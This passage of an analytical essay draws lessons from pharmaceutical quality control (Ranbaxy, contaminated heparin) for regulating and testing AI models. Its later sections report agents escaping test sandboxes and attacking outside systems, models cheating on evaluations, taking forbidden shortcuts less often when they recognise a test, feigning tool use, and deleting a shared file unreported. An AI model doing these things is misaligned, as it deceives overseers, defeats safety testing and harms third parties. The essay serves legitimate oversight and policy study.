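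These evaluators resemble the FDA inspectors who spent nearly a year in one plant. Unlike Ranbaxy's consultants, whose warnings went to the company, they can publish. But they have access because the companies agreed to it, and they can't reject a model. The companies' redactions do little damage if they protect trade secrets, but would defeat the purpose if they removed a failing test result.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). As with adulteration, the Commission can act on a breach of the AI Act's duties without proving that the model injured anyone. Reuters (December 2026) relayed a Bloomberg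 report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. FDA has no comparable gap for factories, which it can inspect before approving a drug.

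The United States has no such law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies.

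| Drug system's lever | Embedded evaluators | European Commission | US bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access that the company can't refuse | No, by agreement | Yes, it can evaluate models | Yes, most directly in the SAFE AI Act |
| Approval before sale | No | No | MONITOR Act only |
| Power to stop sales | No | Yes | Yes, in all three |
| Penalties | Bad publicity only | Fines | Include liability for harm to third parties in the SAFE AI Act |
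| In-house unit that must be able to reject the product | No | No | Not among the reported provisions |

A regulator's power to block a product depends on the legal standard it must meet. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that under a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. A drug regulator held to that standard couldn't have stopped any of Barr's 24 products.

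AI developers' lack of a quality unit, a department that can refuse a release, may matter as much as the lack of laws. An outside evaluator can examine a few models a year, while a company makes release decisions all the time. A law could require each developer to have a quality unit that records its reasons. Evaluators could then check those records, as FDA inspectors do.

Wolin's rules on retesting would be useful to such a department. A language model can give a harmful answer once and then five safe ones to the same prompt. This variation comes from the model, not from the testing, so the harmful answer is more like the weak codeine tablet than a laboratory error. The developer should decide beforehand how many runs to make, count every run rather than dismiss the harmful one as a fluke, and investigate the failure even if the average passes.

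Davis's warning also applies here. A developer that tests its models more thoroughly will find more failures and look worse than a competitor that hardly tests. Regulators can weaken the incentive to test less by requiring a minimum set of tests from every developer, and by punishing concealed or uninvestigated failures more heavily than those a developer reports.

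## General-purpose AI: missing specifications and systems that react to testing

An AI developer has to know what a failure is before it can count failures the way Judge Wolin wanted Barr to. Drug validation assumes this is known, because a specification lists the acceptable results in advance. It also assumes that a sample behaves the same in the laboratory as in a patient. The vial factory's camera fits both assumptions fairly well. A general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Claude fits the first only in part, and there is growing evidence that it may not fit the second.

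### No closed list of quality attributes

A tablet has perhaps a dozen quality attributes, and they are the same for everyone who takes it. Millions of people ask a general-purpose model for things as different as tax advice, bedtime stories and computer code. An invented fact is a defect in tax advice but acceptable in a bedtime story. Even the same question can need different answers. A nurse who asks what dose of a painkiller is dangerous needs a number, while someone planning to take that dose needs a different response, and the model often cannot tell which of them is asking.

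The inputs have no limits either. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can receive about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of just 20 fragments. Most would be gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list.

Some abilities and faults come to light only after release. In 2022 researchers found that a language model already on sale solved far more arithmetic problems if the prompt told it to think step by step. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI wasn't tracking this fault at the time.

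A developer can still write a partial specification. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. But a model could avoid all 20 and still give bad advice, and the list grows whenever a new kind of misbehaviour turns up. A traceability matrix for such a model would lack most of its requirements as well as the code that implements them. The developer that releases a model for any purpose can't write a proper specification for it, though a company that builds a narrow product on that model, such as an assistant for train times, can write one for the product.

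### Controlling the process when nobody can describe the product

When drug regulators first licensed vaccines, antitoxins and blood products, which come from living things, no laboratory could describe all the molecules in them. Regulators relied on clinical results and on tight control of the source material and each purification step. People in the industry still say that "the process is the product". A regulator could treat AI training the same way, by controlling the data and the training steps and accepting that nobody can fully describe the resulting network.

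Parts of this are feasible. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied two Olmo 3 models, for which copies from several stages of training are available. They gave each copy 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and collected three answers per prompt. In the larger model, the share of answers with any hint that the model was being tested was 0.9% before fine-tuning, 3.4% after the first round and 6.1% after the final reasoning training. Most of the hints were weak or ambiguous. Drug makers sample half-finished material for a similar reason, to find out which step introduced a change.

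The parallel is weaker for approval. A clinical trial shows that vaccine batches made by a given process protect people from a disease, and process control keeps later batches like the ones in the trial. Most uses of a general-purpose model have had no such trial, so process control has no established result to preserve. Making identical copies of a frozen model is already easy. The hard case is the next model, because the developer deliberately changes the data, the size and the training method. A vaccine maker that changed this much at once would probably have to run new trials.

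Makers of biological medicines can also measure what some of their steps achieve. They add a known amount of virus to a small-scale copy of a purification step and measure how much gets through. A step that removes 99.99% of the virus achieves four tenfold reductions, like four D-values in an autoclave. AI developers have no comparable figure for how much bad behaviour a round of training removes. Training records are worth keeping, and inspectors should be able to read them, but the records can't replace testing the finished model.

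### The heparin that passed its potency test

Testing an incompletely described product has its own risks. Heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is a mixture of sugar chains extracted from pig intestines, so it has no single structure to check. According to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, the early official standards relied on a simple clotting test that compared a sample's effect with that of a known reference. The assumption was that a contaminated sample would be weaker and fail.

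A potency test can detect contamination if the contaminant is inert. If a fifth of the heparin powder is chalk, potency falls to 80%, below a limit of, say, 90%. But if the contaminant has 60% of heparin's effect on clotting, the mixture has 92% of the normal potency and passes.

In 2008, US health authorities received alerts about sudden, severe reactions in dialysis patients. *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization* describes the recalls of heparin and heparin-coated medical devices that followed, first in the United States and then in Europe. In *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery*, Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2014) think millions of American patients probably received contaminated heparin during 2007 and 2008. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, while *Tools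 for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* gives more than 100 deaths in North America alone.

To identify the contaminant, laboratories needed methods that respond to a molecule's structure. They used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which records the radio frequencies that a sample's atoms absorb in a strong magnetic field. These frequencies depend on the neighbouring atoms. They also used capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how fast they move through a thin tube under an electric field. By June 2008 Guerrini and colleagues had identified the main contaminant as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate.

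Chondroitin sulfate occurs naturally in cartilage, but this version carried extra sulfate groups, four on each repeating unit. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* explains that it did harm by setting off a chain of reactions in the blood that released bradykinin, which widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. In rats and pigs, a drug that blocks bradykinin prevented the drop in blood pressure.

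The oversulfated form doesn't occur in nature, so investigators concluded that someone had added it on purpose. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* traced such contaminants to the first steps of production, before purification.

The *United States Pharmacopeia* added NMR and capillary electrophoresis to its heparin standard in 2008. A year later it replaced the clotting test with a more specific measure of how strongly heparin blocks one clotting enzyme. NMR can detect contamination even when patients don't react to it. Researchers in Brazil found the contaminant's NMR peak in heparin from their own hospital. The contaminant made up about 5% of the mass, but none of the patients who received the heparin had reacted. In the laboratory, this contaminant couldn't start the harmful chain of reactions, perhaps because it had lost some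 sulfate during transport or storage.

Testing more bottles with the old method wouldn't have helped, because a thousand contaminated bottles could all have passed. Ranbaxy's records were false, but the heparin results could mislead even when they were recorded accurately. In both cases a person chose to deceive, and the powder itself didn't respond to being tested.

### Models that recognize a test

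An AI model may react to being tested even if nobody designed it to. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. The models answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange was part of a real task or an assessment. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and of the models tested from each company, the newest did best.

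These figures measure what models can do when asked directly. They don't show that a model makes the distinction unprompted or acts on it. Li and colleagues also found that the company whose model had written the real conversations accounted for 11% of the variation in scores.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled were with users who were casually testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

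Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes several experiments. In one, altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed its behaviour on safety tests, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing statements about being tested had little or no effect on open models' answers.

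In a quick experiment for the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

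Developers treat the problem as serious in their own reports, known as system cards. Willison (2025) quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real situations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

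A model's text doesn't always show that it has recognized a test. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also examined the network's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, reports signs of awareness in about 29% of test transcripts. Anthropic found clear signs in 7.6% of individual conversation turns, but the text mentioned this awareness in only 1.1%. An evaluator who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs.

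### Models that exploit flaws in the scoring

A model can also undermine a test by getting a high score without doing the task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this cheating, which it defines as reaching a goal through an action that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. The term doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to find a hidden string of characters. A second model checked the record of every run for attempts to cheat.

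All the models AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* counts five models. AISI treats its counts of attempts as minimums because the monitor may miss some. When AISI asked the models about their actions, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a good deal.

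The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios built around ordinary work, and it shows large differences between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

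| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little, but chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 50%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data, and Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to developers. A low rate could still mean either that the model rarely cheats or that it cheats less in scenarios that look like tests. peralice's result is a reason to check the second possibility for Fable 5.2.

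Testing an AI system sometimes has consequences outside the test. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

If peralice ran the shortcut task 10,000 times with the added line, the estimated cheating rate would be about 7%, give or take half a percentage point. The rate without the line would still be 34%. More runs with the line would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate, just as more clotting tests would not have detected the contaminant in heparin.

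A worst case shows how much this can weaken the zero-failure calculation. Suppose a model never fails when it recognizes a test, and otherwise fails at a fixed rate. Suppose it also classifies 98.9% of test prompts and 5.38% of real prompts as tests, as GPT-5.2 did when asked. Only 1.1% of test prompts can then reveal a failure, while 94.6% of real prompts can produce one, so failures are 86 times as common in use as in testing. With 3,000 clean test results, the developer would normally rule out failure rates above 0.1%. Here it could rule out only rates above 8.6% in use. If the model recognized every test, clean results would put no limit on the failure rate in use, however many there were.

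The true factor is probably smaller, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not act on that knowledge. But a developer that doesn't know the factor can't correct for it. Li and colleagues also point out that a model might behave worse in a test if it treats the consequences as unreal, so even the direction of the correction is uncertain. Forecasts of rare failures based on test prompts have the same weakness.

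### Tests drawn from real use

One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted misbehaviour in these replies to forecast how often it would occur after release, then checked the forecast against real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In the simulations, three measures of evaluation awareness were all within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use.

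The forecasts were useful, but their accuracy varied. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. On the banned-content categories, where the team could compare it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual set. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

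Other limits are harder to remove. Old conversations can't show how people will use an ability that the old model lacked. A sample of one million conversations will also usually miss rare disasters, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million has less than a 10% chance of appearing in it. For agents, the simulation has to imitate files and websites that have since changed. OpenAI had another model imitate them, and with enough background information the results became hard to tell from real sessions. Outside evaluators don't have the developer's conversations. When the team used a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

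Developers can at least check how realistic their existing tests are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares test scenarios with records of AISI staff using a coding agent. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real use, and finds similar rates except in tests that try to trick it into breaking its rules. The second comparison counts only the awareness of being tested that a model puts into words, which for Claude Mythos Preview was a small part of the total.

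### Examining the model's internals

Chemists exposed the heparin contaminant by examining its structure as well as its effect. AI researchers hope to do something similar by reading a network's internal activity. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair mentioning a real user and the other an evaluator. They averaged the differences in network activity across the pairs to get a direction, which they used to score new prompts. In all six open models they studied, at least one layer separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 70%, on the same scale as before.

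A score of 70% is well above guessing but far below what a drug laboratory would accept. It means the method ranks three in ten pairs the wrong way round. The method may also respond to something that merely tends to accompany tests, such as a formal style. Its internal scores correlated only weakly with what the models wrote (below 0.19), so evaluators can't use one to confirm the other. It also lacks the well-understood physics and pure reference samples that NMR relies on.

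Researchers can make a rough reference sample by planting a known fault in a model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a team that trained a model to add certain labels to its code only during tests. When the team shifted the model's internal activity towards that of real use, the labels became less common, as they should. The planted fault serves the same purpose as a strip of spores in an autoclave, but a fault that arises by itself in training may be harder to find. Examining a model's internals also requires access to its weights, which few outside evaluators have.

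In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that recognition of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of test transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Even if these figures are accurate, the card gives little idea of how the model's behaviour changed or by how much, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without that information, readers can't tell whether to trust the other results slightly less or hardly at all.

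### Safety cases

When no single test is conclusive, a developer can set out everything it relies on in a safety case. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

Suppose an AI company wants to let a model write code on its own servers. Its safety case might argue that the model can't do serious damage unnoticed, that it doesn't try to, and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Each claim needs its own evidence. Underperforming in tests would undermine the first claim, and behaving well only in tests would undermine the second. The third is easier to check because staff can plant harmful changes in the code and count how many the monitors catch. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how recognizable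 each test is alongside its result so that readers can see which claims rest on weak evidence.

The advantage of a safety case over a pass mark is that new evidence can change its conclusion. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. But no specification defines "low", and the company that wants to release the model also writes the safety case. Someone outside the company has to look for missing evidence, and AISI warns that fast release schedules may leave evaluators too little time to do this well.

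A safety case does not solve the problem of specification either, because it has to name a use and a setting. A developer might write a convincing safety case for a model that only reviews code inside the company, with every action logged, but be able to say very little about the same model's safety once anyone can download it.
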